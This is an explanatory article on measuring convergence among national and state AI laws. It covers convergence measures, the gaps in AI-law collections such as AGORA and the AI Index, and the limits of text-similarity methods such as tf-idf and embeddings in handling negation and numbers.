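# Measuring whether countries' AI laws are converging by analysing their texts

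## What it means for laws to converge

Laws converge when they become more similar across jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is any body that makes its own rules, such as a country, a state within a country, or the European Union. Political scientists have studied convergence for decades in fields such as environmental protection and data privacy. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because governments are writing AI laws quickly, and many of these laws cover the same matters, such as testing, incident reporting and the computing power used to train a model. US state legislatures introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted about 150, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Researchers compare such texts, by hand or with software, to find out whether jurisdictions are moving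 towards shared requirements.

Whether two laws appear to converge depends a good deal on what counts as shared. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be checked against safety requirements before they reach the market. The "Great American AI Act", a discussion draft that two members of the US Congress released in June 2026, would also require a check before release. But the EU lets a manufacturer declare for itself that its product conforms, while the US draft would require an independent third party to make the assessment. The US draft is also about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rather than high-risk systems. Comparing the two texts by topic would therefore show agreement, while comparing them by who must do what would show two different duties.

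An instrument is one legal or policy document, such as a statute, a decree, a guideline or a national strategy. A provision is a section or clause of an instrument that sets one or more requirements. Hard law is binding, so a company that ignores it risks a fine or an order to stop. Soft law is official guidance, a code or a declaration that is not binding by itself. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, begins by criticising the use of the word "regulation" for both. The word is applied to the UK government's 2023 "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contained no binding requirements, and to the EU AI Act, which carries financial penalties.

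### Convergence, diffusion, harmonisation and transplant

In *Cross-national policy convergence*, the political scientist Christoph Knill (2005) defines convergence as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period, "regardless of the causal processes". Anyone who claims convergence therefore has to name the characteristic, the set and the period, but doesn't have to explain why the rules became more similar.

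Diffusion is the spread of a rule because one jurisdiction's choice influences another's. Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. Holzinger, Jörgens and Knill, in *State of the art*, describe one camp that includes every channel of influence, even treaty obligations and outright pressure, and another that limits the term to voluntary borrowing. Under either definition, diffusion can happen without convergence, since a government may study a foreign law and adopt something quite different. Braun and Gilardi (2006), who modelled the process, concluded that convergence is only one of its possible outcomes.

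Convergence can also happen without diffusion, when governments respond independently to the same problem. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare this to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. They list independent problem-solving as one of five causes of convergence, along with imposition by a stronger power, harmonisation through international law, competition between economies, and communication between governments. Bennett (1991), in *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?*, had already cautioned analysts against inferring an international cause from international similarity. He came to the subject from data protection, where he had found European and American law growing markedly alike.

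The caution fits AI law well. Generative AI came into wide use at the end of 2022 and governments everywhere noticed, so one would expect a burst of similar laws in the following years whether governments influenced each other or responded separately to the same technology. Sometimes there is more evidence to distinguish the two. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary describes the three as apparently a coordinated set, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. If that description is right, the similarity among these laws is a result of diffusion.

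Harmonisation occurs when governments accept a legal obligation, usually as members of an international institution, to adopt similar rules. Holzinger and Knill distinguish total harmonisation, which sets one standard for all countries, from minimum harmonisation, which sets a minimum but lets countries keep stricter rules, so some differences remain. Because the EU AI Act applies in every member state, a study that counted those states as separate cases would find strong convergence among them, but this would only reflect their shared membership of the EU.

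A legal transplant is the movement of a rule, or a whole body of rules, from one legal system into another. The legal historian Alan Watson made the term common in the 1970s and thought such borrowing was a main cause of legal change. The comparative lawyer Pierre Legrand replied that only the words of a rule are transferred, because its meaning depends on the courts, habits and concepts around it. Text analysis can find copied words relatively easily, but if Legrand is even partly right, they are weak evidence that two jurisdictions now require the same thing.

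### Four measures

Policy researchers measure convergence in four main ways, each named after a Greek letter. All four require a rule to be expressed as a number. Let $x_{i,t}$ be that number for jurisdiction $i$ at time $t$, such as the number of days a law allows for reporting an incident. Let $N$ be the number of jurisdictions and $\bar{x}_t$ the average of $x_{i,t}$ across them.

Sigma-convergence is a fall in the spread. Holzinger and Knill use the standard deviation. Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger, in *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence*, divide it by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation:

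$$CV_t=\frac{1}{\bar{x}_t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{i,t}-\bar{x}_t)^2}$$

There is sigma-convergence between two dates if $CV_{t_1}<CV_{t_0}$. It is the most common of the four measures.

Beta-convergence is catching up by laggards. The idea is familiar from research on economic growth, where poor economies converge on rich ones by growing faster. The usual test regresses each jurisdiction's change on its starting point:

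$$x_{i,t_1}-x_{i,t_0}=\alpha+\beta x_{i,t_0}+\varepsilon_i$$

A negative $\beta$ means that the jurisdictions furthest behind moved the most.

Gamma-convergence is a change in the ranking. Rank the jurisdictions by strictness at both dates, let $d_i$ be the difference between jurisdiction $i$'s two ranks, and compute the rank correlation (this form assumes no ties):

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

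A value near 1 means the order has hardly changed, while a low value means laggards have overtaken leaders. Calling this convergence is odd, because a group can reshuffle completely without its members becoming more alike. The measure makes most sense as a supplement to beta.

Delta-convergence is a fall in the distance to a model, such as the strictest law in the set. If the model's setting is $m$, the average distance is

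$$D_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_{i,t}-m|$$

and there is delta-convergence if $D_{t_1}<D_{t_0}$.

An invented case with two jurisdictions shows how much these measures can disagree. Country A gives companies 16 days to report an incident and country B gives them 30. Some years later, A still allows 16 days and B has cut its deadline to 2. The standard deviation is still 7 days, so there is no sigma-convergence. But the mean has dropped from 23 days to 9, which raises the coefficient of variation from 0.30 to 0.78 and indicates strong divergence. Only B, the laggard, has changed its deadline ($\beta=-2$), and the ranking has reversed ($\rho=-1$), so there is both beta- and gamma-convergence. Whether there is delta-convergence depends on the model law used for comparison. The average distance falls from 21 days to 7 if the model law has a 2-day deadline, but rises from 7 to 21 if it has a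 30-day deadline.

In real data, one or two countries can determine whether a group appears to converge or diverge. *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (Holzinger, 2006) examines environmental rules in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. Among the 17 countries that limited the sulphur content of gas oil, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.77 to 0.98 during the 1990s, but without Bulgaria it fell from 0.49 to 0.18. For nitrogen oxide emissions from cars, 17 countries converged, but without Hungary and Ireland the remaining 15 diverged. A country that adopts an unusual first limit value also widens the spread, even while the early adopters are converging.

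Heichel, Pape and Sommerer (2005) reviewed the empirical studies of convergence in *Is there convergence in convergence research?* and found that results often differed on how much convergence had occurred. The studies were also hard to compare because they used different measures and methods. It is therefore nearly impossible to interpret a finding of convergence without knowing which measure was used.

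### Ten jurisdictions and one duty

Most of what a reader can extract from an AI law is answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it requires an independent audit. Numerical coding records these answers as ones and zeros. If a share $p$ of jurisdictions has a given duty, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which rises as $p$ approaches one half and falls after that.

If ten jurisdictions adopt the same duty one after another, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 after the first adoption, peaks at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after the fifth, and falls back to 0.09 after the ninth. Sigma therefore indicates divergence for the first half of the process, even though each step is another jurisdiction adopting the same duty.

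Variance does measure disagreement, since ten jurisdictions split evenly over a rule disagree more than ten of which only one has it. But if the rule has spread from one jurisdiction to five, someone asking whether governments are settling on a shared requirement would want the answer "yes, so far", and the rising variance suggests the opposite. AI law is young, and many of its duties are probably still at the stage where fewer than half of jurisdictions have adopted them and further adoption raises the variance.

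Comparing jurisdictions in pairs doesn't solve the problem by itself. Ten jurisdictions make 45 pairs. If five jurisdictions have the duty, both members have it in 10 pairs, neither has it in 10, and only one has it in 25. The measured level of agreement depends heavily on whether pairs in which neither has the duty count as agreeing, especially early on, when few jurisdictions have it.

| Jurisdictions with the duty | Variance | Share of pairs that agree, shared absence counted | Share of pairs that agree, shared absence left out |
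|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The third column falls and then recovers, a mirror image of the variance. The last column rises all the way.

Statisticians have names for the two ways of counting. For two laws and a checklist of duties, let $a$ be the number of duties that both contain, $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only one or only the other contains, and $d$ the number that neither contains. Simple matching and the Jaccard index are then

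$$\text{simple matching}=\frac{a+d}{a+b+c+d}\qquad\text{Jaccard}=\frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

Suppose the checklist has 40 duties and each law contains four of them, two in common. Simple matching gives 36/40, or 0.90, while Jaccard gives 2/6, or 0.33. If the researcher adds 60 duties that neither law contains, simple matching rises to 0.96 and Jaccard stays at 0.33. A long checklist can therefore produce high agreement under simple matching even when the laws have few duties in common.

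Holzinger tested how this choice affects a real result, using 40 environmental policies in the same 24 countries. When she scored two countries that both lacked a policy as dissimilar, similarity rose from 0.03 in 1970 to 0.12 in 1980, 0.30 in 1990 and 0.65 in 2000. When she scored them as similar, the figures were 0.82, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.74. The same data therefore show either three decades of strong convergence or two decades of divergence followed by a partial recovery. The first rule, which she prefers, is a little harsher than Jaccard, because it scores shared absence as zero while Jaccard ignores it. The second series is lowest in 1990, which fits the ten-jurisdiction example. Knill and colleagues, working on the same project, report that the average policy was in force in 46% of the countries that year.

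Leaving out shared absences also loses information. Two governments may both have considered a duty, such as a duty to get a licence before training large models, and turned it down. Jaccard discards that agreement along with all the duties that neither ever considered. The text of a law rarely shows whether a missing duty was rejected or never considered.

### Why one date is not enough

Laws converge when they become more similar over time, so a comparison at a single date can show how similar they are but not whether they have converged. Suppose two jurisdictions share 60% of their duties today. If they shared 40% three years ago, they have converged, but if they shared 80%, they have diverged.

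Laws can also be revoked. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* classified five early attempts at binding AI rules, including US Executive Order 14110, which required developers of advanced models to report the computing resources they used in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The duty would therefore appear in a 2024 snapshot but not in one from 2026, and a researcher with only the later snapshot would not know it had been removed.

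A proper test needs the texts in force at two or more dates, with the same jurisdictions and categories at each. The choice of dates also affects the result. In Holzinger's environmental data, similarity in the presence of policies rose by 0.09 in the 1970s and by 0.51 in the 1990s, so a study of either decade alone would have given a poor idea of the other. (The 1990s figure is corrected for pairs that were already alike and could not converge further. Without that correction it is 0.35.) In studies of AI law, the early date usually falls before most jurisdictions had any AI statute, so the treatment of shared absence can largely determine the result. Simple matching counts shared absence as agreement, which means it rates countries with no AI laws as identical and records the first law as divergence.

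### Five levels of agreement

Two jurisdictions can agree at one level and differ at the next. Incident reporting makes a convenient illustration.

1. Topic: both texts deal with AI incidents.
2. Duty: both require the same kind of actor to do the same thing, such as a developer reporting an incident to a public authority.
3. Parameter: the numbers, deadlines and triggers match, including the definition of the event that starts the clock.
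4. Legal force: both texts bind, with comparable sanctions, or both are voluntary.
5. Practice: companies do in fact report, and authorities act on the reports in similar ways.

The second and third levels closely resemble those used in environmental research, which distinguishes the presence of a policy, the instrument a government uses (here meaning a tool, such as a tax or a ban) and the instrument's exact setting. In *Theoretical framework*, Holzinger and Knill predicted most convergence on presence and least on settings. They reasoned that governments agree on presence as long as each has some policy on the same problem, whereas a setting can take practically any value, and governments can agree on it only if they already agree on having a policy and on the instrument.

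The data support them. Over the three decades, Holzinger found that similarity rose on average by 0.27 per decade for presence, 0.24 for instruments and 0.12 for settings. Knill and colleagues found a sharper contrast. The average share of countries adopting a policy rose from 11% in 1970 to 78% in 2000, but the coefficient of variation for settings ended slightly higher than it started (0.68 compared with 0.58), so the limits countries set were about as scattered as before. Settings became more similar by Holzinger's measure but not by Knill's, apparently because Holzinger's scoring counts the adoption of any limit value as a step towards similarity. These findings concern environmental limits, but the reasoning also applies to AI laws, and it would be rash to infer that laws with the same headings set the same deadlines or thresholds.

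The three US state laws share a topic but differ in the duties they impose. All of them deal with the safety of frontier AI, but only the Illinois law requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. The British and European uses of "regulation" differ in legal force. Legal force doesn't rank neatly above the other three levels, because a voluntary code can match a statute's duties and numbers and still leave companies free to ignore it.

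Practice can differ even more from the text of a law. Holzinger and Knill say that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation, and they limited their analysis to what governments adopt. Practice can also converge while the texts remain different. The GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with the EU's data protection regulation. If they do, companies will behave alike in places whose laws differ.

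### Comparing functions instead of labels

Comparative lawyers faced the problem of labels long before AI laws were counted, and their standard answer is the functional method, which Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz set out in the field's best-known textbook. The comparatist starts from a practical problem that each society has to solve and asks how each legal system solves it, whatever the solution is called and whichever part of the law contains it. For AI, the problem might be how to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. One country may require a "conformity assessment", another may require "independent verification", and a third may rely on ordinary liability law that never mentions AI. A search for shared terms would miss the resemblance between the first two and miss the third altogether. A checklist applied only to AI statutes would also give the third country a zero.

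Critics mainly object that the functional method presupposes its result. It assumes that societies face the same problems in the same form, and Zweigert and Kötz went further and recommended presuming that developed legal systems reach similar practical results. A researcher who starts from these assumptions will tend to find similarity, especially since almost any two rules serve the same function if it is described loosely enough. For example, the EU AI Act and the American draft both require a check before the product reaches the market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary calls the similarities striking. But the American draft requires someone other than the manufacturer to do the check, while the European rule lets manufacturers declare conformity themselves. The duties are therefore the same if described as a check before sale, but different if the description includes who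 does the check. Both descriptions are accurate, so a researcher who wants to test for convergence has to choose one before reading the laws.

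## The collections of AI law and their gaps

A researcher also has to choose which laws to analyse. Gathering the AI laws of dozens of countries takes a lot of work in many languages, so researchers may prefer to start from an existing corpus, a collection of legal texts assembled for analysis. Four organisations maintain large collections of AI law and policy. All four are incomplete, and each has its own rule for what to include, so a trend computed from any of them partly reflects that rule.

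### Four collections

The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA) is the collection best suited to text analysis, because researchers can download its full texts in bulk. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), builds it with researchers at Purdue University. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) lists convergence among the questions the archive could help answer. A document qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. It doesn't have to contain the words "artificial intelligence", so a law on self-driving vehicles can qualify. A passing mention of AI in a bill's introductory findings is not enough.

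AGORA held over 1,000 documents in June 2026, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* (2026). Most of them are American. AGORA aims for complete coverage only of US federal law, meaning everything that Congress and the agencies have enacted or proposed since 2020, according to the Observatory's *Documentation*. Staff collect the rest ad hoc, including the laws of US states. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) used 947 of the documents in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* and report that the US Congress had issued more than half of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which classifies AGORA's documents with a language model, warns that they are predominantly American, in English and proposed by governments, and do not represent the world.

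Analysts at Digital Policy Alert, a project of the St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, monitor the G20 group of large economies daily and log changes in digital policy, such as a new bill, a decree or a fine, with a link to the official source. They logged more than 600 AI developments between January 2021 and mid-2024. Digital Policy Alert (2024) also compared eleven whole rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and identified 74 different requirements, which occurred 744 times. Seven jurisdictions is a small set, but texts tagged by requirement are much closer to what is needed to measure convergence than a list of titles.

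The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the broadest collection. Its Policy Navigator covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. An initiative need not be a law, and one entry in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) describes the Navigator's own database. National contact points and OECD analysts submit the entries, so a country's coverage depends partly on how diligently its officials report. The Navigator's predecessor, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), listed over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and the EU in March 2025. Some of the growth since then comes from covering more places, but the totals don't show how much.

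Lawyers and compliance staff often use the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023) of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Only IAPP members can access it. Jones describes it as covering a subset of jurisdictions and not every initiative within them. The IAPP last updated it on 6 October 2026. It combines statutes, national strategies and voluntary guidelines, with commentary and notes on related privacy law. A separate tracker covers US states and is limited to bills that apply to private organisations across sectors.

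### What the AI Index counts

Digital Policy Alert's data also feed a simpler statistic, the number of AI laws each country has passed. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts only enacted laws and gives totals for the G20 countries from 2016 to 2025. The US has the most, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which republishes the data, describes the method as automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis and manual checks.

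These totals measure how active legislatures have been. In 2025 Japan passed a law that promotes AI research and creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. The US passed one that requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a report. Each law adds one to its country's total, though they have almost nothing in common. Laws can even have opposing aims. In the US that year, Utah required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, while Montana limited the government's power to restrict private use of computing. If every G20 country passed exactly one AI law next year, the coefficient of variation of the totals would fall, and this could be misread as sigma-convergence whatever the laws contained.

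Deregulation can also raise a count of AI regulations. Stanford HAI's list of US federal AI regulations for 2025 includes the executive order that replaced President Biden's 2023 order on safe AI and directed agencies to undo conflicting actions. It also includes an export-control rule that the government issued in January and rescinded in May.

Counts of mentions are even further from measuring convergence. The 2025 edition of the AI Index had a section on mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, which would have counted a speech demanding a ban the same as one opposing all regulation. The 2026 policy chapter has no such section. Its nearest equivalent is a count of witnesses at AI-related hearings of the US Congress, which rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025 and is good evidence of attention to AI, but not of convergence.

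The counts also depend heavily on the method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) searched legislation from 114 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and warns that its method has changed.

| Country | 2025 edition, laws passed 2016–24 | 2026 edition, laws passed 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
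| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

A running total of laws passed should never fall, but four of these six totals are lower in the second column, even though it covers an extra year. Joining the two series would make it look as if Russia had abandoned AI law. China's total of one law is also odd, because the 2026 edition's own timeline includes the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March 2025. Apparently the count includes statutes but not regulators' measures, so it understates AI law in any country that governs AI mainly through its regulators.

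The number of AI laws in a collection also depends on how it divides large laws. Stanford HAI counts an omnibus law once, however many AI provisions it contains, while AGORA's staff split such laws, especially the annual US defence authorisation act, into separate documents. This helps explain why the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found, contrary to conventional wisdom, that Congress has enacted many AI laws and provisions since 2020, often for military and public safety uses.

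### AI rules outside AI laws

AGORA leaves out most laws of general application. Arnold and colleagues give the example of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by employers whether or not they use AI. The act is out of scope because it predates modern machine learning, but a regulation or guidance document that applies it to AI would be in scope. Arnold and colleagues exclude older laws like this because the body of law that might bear on AI is potentially unbounded, and people would disagree about what belongs in it.

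This is a serious gap when comparing countries. Suppose countries A and B both give people the right to contest an automated decision, A in a new AI act and B in a ten-year-old data protection act. A corpus of AI laws would include the right for A but not for B, so B would appear to lack it. If B later repeats the right in an AI statute, the corpus would show convergence in that year, though nobody's obligations have changed. If a regulator enforces an old law against AI companies without publishing any AI guidance, there is no document to collect.

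A corpus limited to AI laws is likely to miss some of the duties that countries share most widely. Digital Policy Alert's 2024 comparison covered eleven rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. The rulebooks drew on ten policy areas, including data governance, consumer protection, competition and labour law. Only three requirements appeared in all seven jurisdictions, and these concerned data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. Many countries already had the first two in general statutes before they wrote any AI law.

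The same difficulty arises within a collection that covers all of digital policy. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate social media accounts as well as AI companions and chatbots accessible to minors. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it under content moderation, so someone who read only the AI section would not find it.

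### Bills and strategies

That AI section contains documents of very different legal force. The highlights for September 2026 include a call by 20 governments and the EU for control of frontier models, a Chinese safety governance framework, an Australian bill and an Italian decree that implements part of the EU AI Act. Only the Italian decree is clearly hard law.

Mixing strategies with statutes can distort a trend. The IAPP observes that governments usually begin with a national strategy or an ethics policy and legislate later. Strategies often endorse the same broad principles, while statutes have to specify who must do what. The texts in a mixed corpus may therefore become less alike over time, even if every government is moving towards the same duties.

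Bills cause more trouble because there are so many of them. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills in 2024 and Congress passed 4, according to the 2025 AI Index. A hypothetical example shows how including bills can affect a trend. In 2024 country A has a law requiring testing, incident reporting, independent audits and labelling. Country B has no AI law, but its parliament is debating a bill with the same four duties. By 2026 B has passed the bill with only testing and incident reporting, and A's law has not changed. The table gives the Jaccard index for the two countries' duties.

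| What the corpus includes | 2024 | 2026 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted laws only | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Convergence |
| Enacted laws and pending bills | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Divergence |
| Enacted laws and every version of every bill | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 | No change |

The first row is the right one for studying what companies must do, and the second fairly describes what lawmakers were considering. The third comes from mistakenly keeping the bill's old text after parliament replaced it. Real bills also change like this, as when Texas passed its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act in 2025 after removing most of the private-sector obligations in the original proposal.

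### Amended and repealed versions

Even after excluding bills, a study must still establish which laws were in force on a given date. AGORA gives each document one status (proposed, enacted or defunct) and the date it acquired that status. It also has a field for the date of proposal, but none for the date of enactment. The entry for a repealed law therefore may not show when the law began to apply, so a study of change over time could miss revoked rules such as Executive Order 14110.

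"Enacted" also includes laws that have yet to take effect. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI act in May 2024, and the state then postponed the act's main compliance dates to mid-2026. The act's status would have been "enacted" throughout.

Comparing dated releases of the whole archive solves part of this problem. The Emerging Technology Observatory numbers the releases of its *AGORA Dataset* (2026), and version 1.30.0 is dated 16 June 2026. But each release adds old documents as well as new ones. The 67 additions in the four months to June 2026 include Ghana's national AI strategy, from October 2023, and an Arkansas statute from April 2025. A researcher who used the release date as the document's date would wrongly conclude that Ghana adopted its strategy in 2026.

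The texts can be out of date. The Observatory describes them as unofficial copies and advises particular caution with bills that were still pending in Congress when staff collected them. Mathur and colleagues built a system to answer questions from the archive. When a recent document was missing, the system often retrieved a related but outdated one, which could lead to a confident wrong answer.

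### Translations

Most software for comparing texts works best when they are all in one language, which for AI law is usually English. Unless a government publishes an official English version, the analyst is comparing a translator's words. South Korea's AI statute is called both the "AI Basic Act" and a "Framework Act" in English because translators render the same Korean term in two ways. Translators also render the Chinese word *yingdang*, common in regulations, as either "shall" or "should". A coder may therefore record the same provision as a duty or a recommendation, depending on the translation.

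Translation can also make laws look more alike than they are. If a translator uses the EU AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" for roughly similar roles in a foreign law, the English text will share vocabulary with the EU act that the original does not. Keeping the original texts avoids this but requires people or software that can read them. The corpus behind *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) keeps 47 of its 242 documents in their original language.

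### The EU and the American states

Results can depend heavily on whether a study counts the EU AI Act once or 27 times. In a hypothetical study of the EU and nine other jurisdictions, none of which shares any duties with the EU or with each other, counting the EU once gives 45 pairs with an average similarity of zero. Counting the member states separately gives 36 jurisdictions and 630 pairs. In 351 of those pairs, both members are EU countries bound by the same act, so average similarity rises to 0.56. The 2026 AI Index avoids this error, but its ranking has no entry for the EU, so the AI Act doesn't appear in it.

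American states, by contrast, are easy to merge by mistake. AGORA's table of issuing authorities gives "United States" as the jurisdiction for California. A study that grouped documents by that field would attribute the incident-reporting duty in California's 2025 law on large AI developers to the whole country. Leaving the states out would be no better, since they pass far more AI laws than Congress does. The AI Index probably undercounts state AI laws because it includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

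### What a suitable corpus would record

To measure convergence, a corpus would need to show which rules applied in each jurisdiction on any given date. This requires the text of every version of each document, with the dates on which it was proposed, enacted, brought into force, amended and repealed. Executive Order 14110 would then appear in a search for July 2024 but not in one for July 2025. The date on which staff collected each document should be recorded separately, so that users don't mistake late additions, such as Ghana's strategy, for new policy.

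The corpus's basic unit would be the provision, because a broad law may contain dozens of AI duties and a short statute only one. Researchers would need to label each provision with its legal force and the level of government that issued it, and link laws that carry out the same rule, such as the EU AI Act and Italy's implementing decree. They would also need to keep the original wording beside any translation and record the translator's name. The corpus should also include relevant provisions of data protection, product safety and other general laws. To limit the work of finding these, researchers could fix a list of duties in advance and search each country's general laws only for those.

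Failed bills are worth keeping under their own label because they are some of the best evidence that a legislature considered a duty and rejected it. The corpus should also record searches that found nothing. Otherwise, a blank entry could mean either that a country lacks the duty or that nobody looked for it.

All this takes a lot of work, which is a reason to cover a small, fixed set of jurisdictions in depth rather than many thinly. Of the 68 jurisdictions in *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, 45 have only a single document. Twenty is more manageable, and Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) had outside experts help verify their findings for each jurisdiction in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

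## Comparing the wording of whole documents

Once researchers have a corpus, the easiest way to look for convergence is to have software score how similar each pair of documents is. If the average score rises between two dates, the laws appear to be converging. The software turns each document into a list of numbers and compares the lists. These numbers mostly reflect a document's subject matter, so two laws on the same subject can score as similar even if they impose different duties.

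### From words to numbers

The simplest list has one entry for each word in the corpus, and the entry is the number of times the document uses that word. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction grows with the words that both documents use. The bottom adjusts for the size of the lists, so repeating a document's full text doesn't change the score. With word counts, the score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

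The sentence "Provider shall report serious incident within 15 days" has eight different words. Adding "not" after "shall" gives a sentence of nine words, eight of which appear in the original. The score is $8/(\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{9})$, or 0.94, even though the new sentence forbids what the original requires. The paraphrase "Developers must disclose any grave malfunction in 360 hours or less" imposes almost the same duty as the original but scores 0 because they have no words in common. Changing "15 days" to "2 days" gives 7/8, or 0.88, so shortening the deadline lowers the score more than adding "not" does. Word order doesn't affect the score, so "The provider shall inform the deployer" and "The deployer shall inform the provider" score 1.

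Term frequency–inverse document frequency, or tf-idf, reduces the weight of words that appear in many documents. The weight of term $t$ in document $d$ is

$$w_{t,d}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}\times\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}_t}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ is the number of times the term occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $\mathrm{df}_t$ is the number that contain the term. In a corpus of 100 laws, the multiplier is about 3.0 for a word found in five of them and zero for a word found in all of them. This is useful against boilerplate, but it makes the problem with "not" worse. Nearly every law contains the word, and if all of them do, its weight is zero and the duty and the prohibition score exactly 1. Many researchers also delete common words before they count anything, and the standard lists of words to delete usually include "not".

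Topic models group words that tend to occur in the same documents. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the classic version, a topic is a set of probabilities over words and a document is a mixture of topics. The probability of word $w$ in document $d$ is then

$$p(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(w\mid k)\,p(k\mid d)$$

The researcher chooses $K$, the number of topics, and the software estimates the probabilities. If the most likely words in a topic are "incident", "notify" and "authority", the researcher will probably name it "incident reporting". Each law becomes a short list of topic shares, perhaps 30% incident reporting and 10% research funding. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) reviews several studies of this kind, including one that used LDA to group 12 early national AI strategies by priority and another that found significant differences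 in priorities among China, the EU and the US. Topic shares are a reasonable way to find out what governments write about, but a law that requires incident reports could have the same shares as one that exempts companies from making them.

Embeddings come from neural networks trained to place related texts close together. Older models such as Word2Vec give each word one fixed list of numbers. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successors adjust a word's numbers based on the words around it, and can combine the results into one list for a whole sentence or passage. This largely solves the paraphrase problem, because "grave malfunction" and "serious incident" occur in similar contexts, so they get similar numbers.

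Length is still a difficulty because many embedding models accept only a few hundred words at a time and ignore the rest without warning. A researcher who feeds in a whole statute may get an embedding of only its first page. The usual remedy is to embed each sentence separately and average the results. *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) counts 2,535 sentences in the EU AI Act. With most of the models used in that paper, averaging would reduce all of them to one list of 768 numbers.

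### Negation, numbers and exceptions

Embeddings have the same problem with "not". In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity and used software to negate one sentence in each pair. Cao then checked whether popular embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. The negation was closer in 99% of cases when people had rated the pair as almost unrelated, 52% when they had rated it as roughly equivalent, and about 23% when they had rated it as nearly identical.

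This behaviour is useful for search, because a sentence and its negation are about the same thing, and someone looking for rules on incident reporting would want to find both. Cao points out that the usual human ratings of similarity are also based mainly on topic, and that retraining a model to notice negation may make it worse at search. Cao's solution gives more weight to the numbers that respond to negation, but only for tasks where negation matters. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains models on contrasting sentences. It covers hedging as well as negation, so this approach might help a model tell "shall" from "should".

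Embedding models handle numbers even worse. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. A model passed if it placed the question closer to the right answer. The models averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.8 (62%) and no better than chance on four-digit integers. The questions were about finance, but the same models are probably not much better with legal deadlines or compute thresholds. Two laws could therefore move from different deadlines to the same one with hardly any effect on their similarity score.

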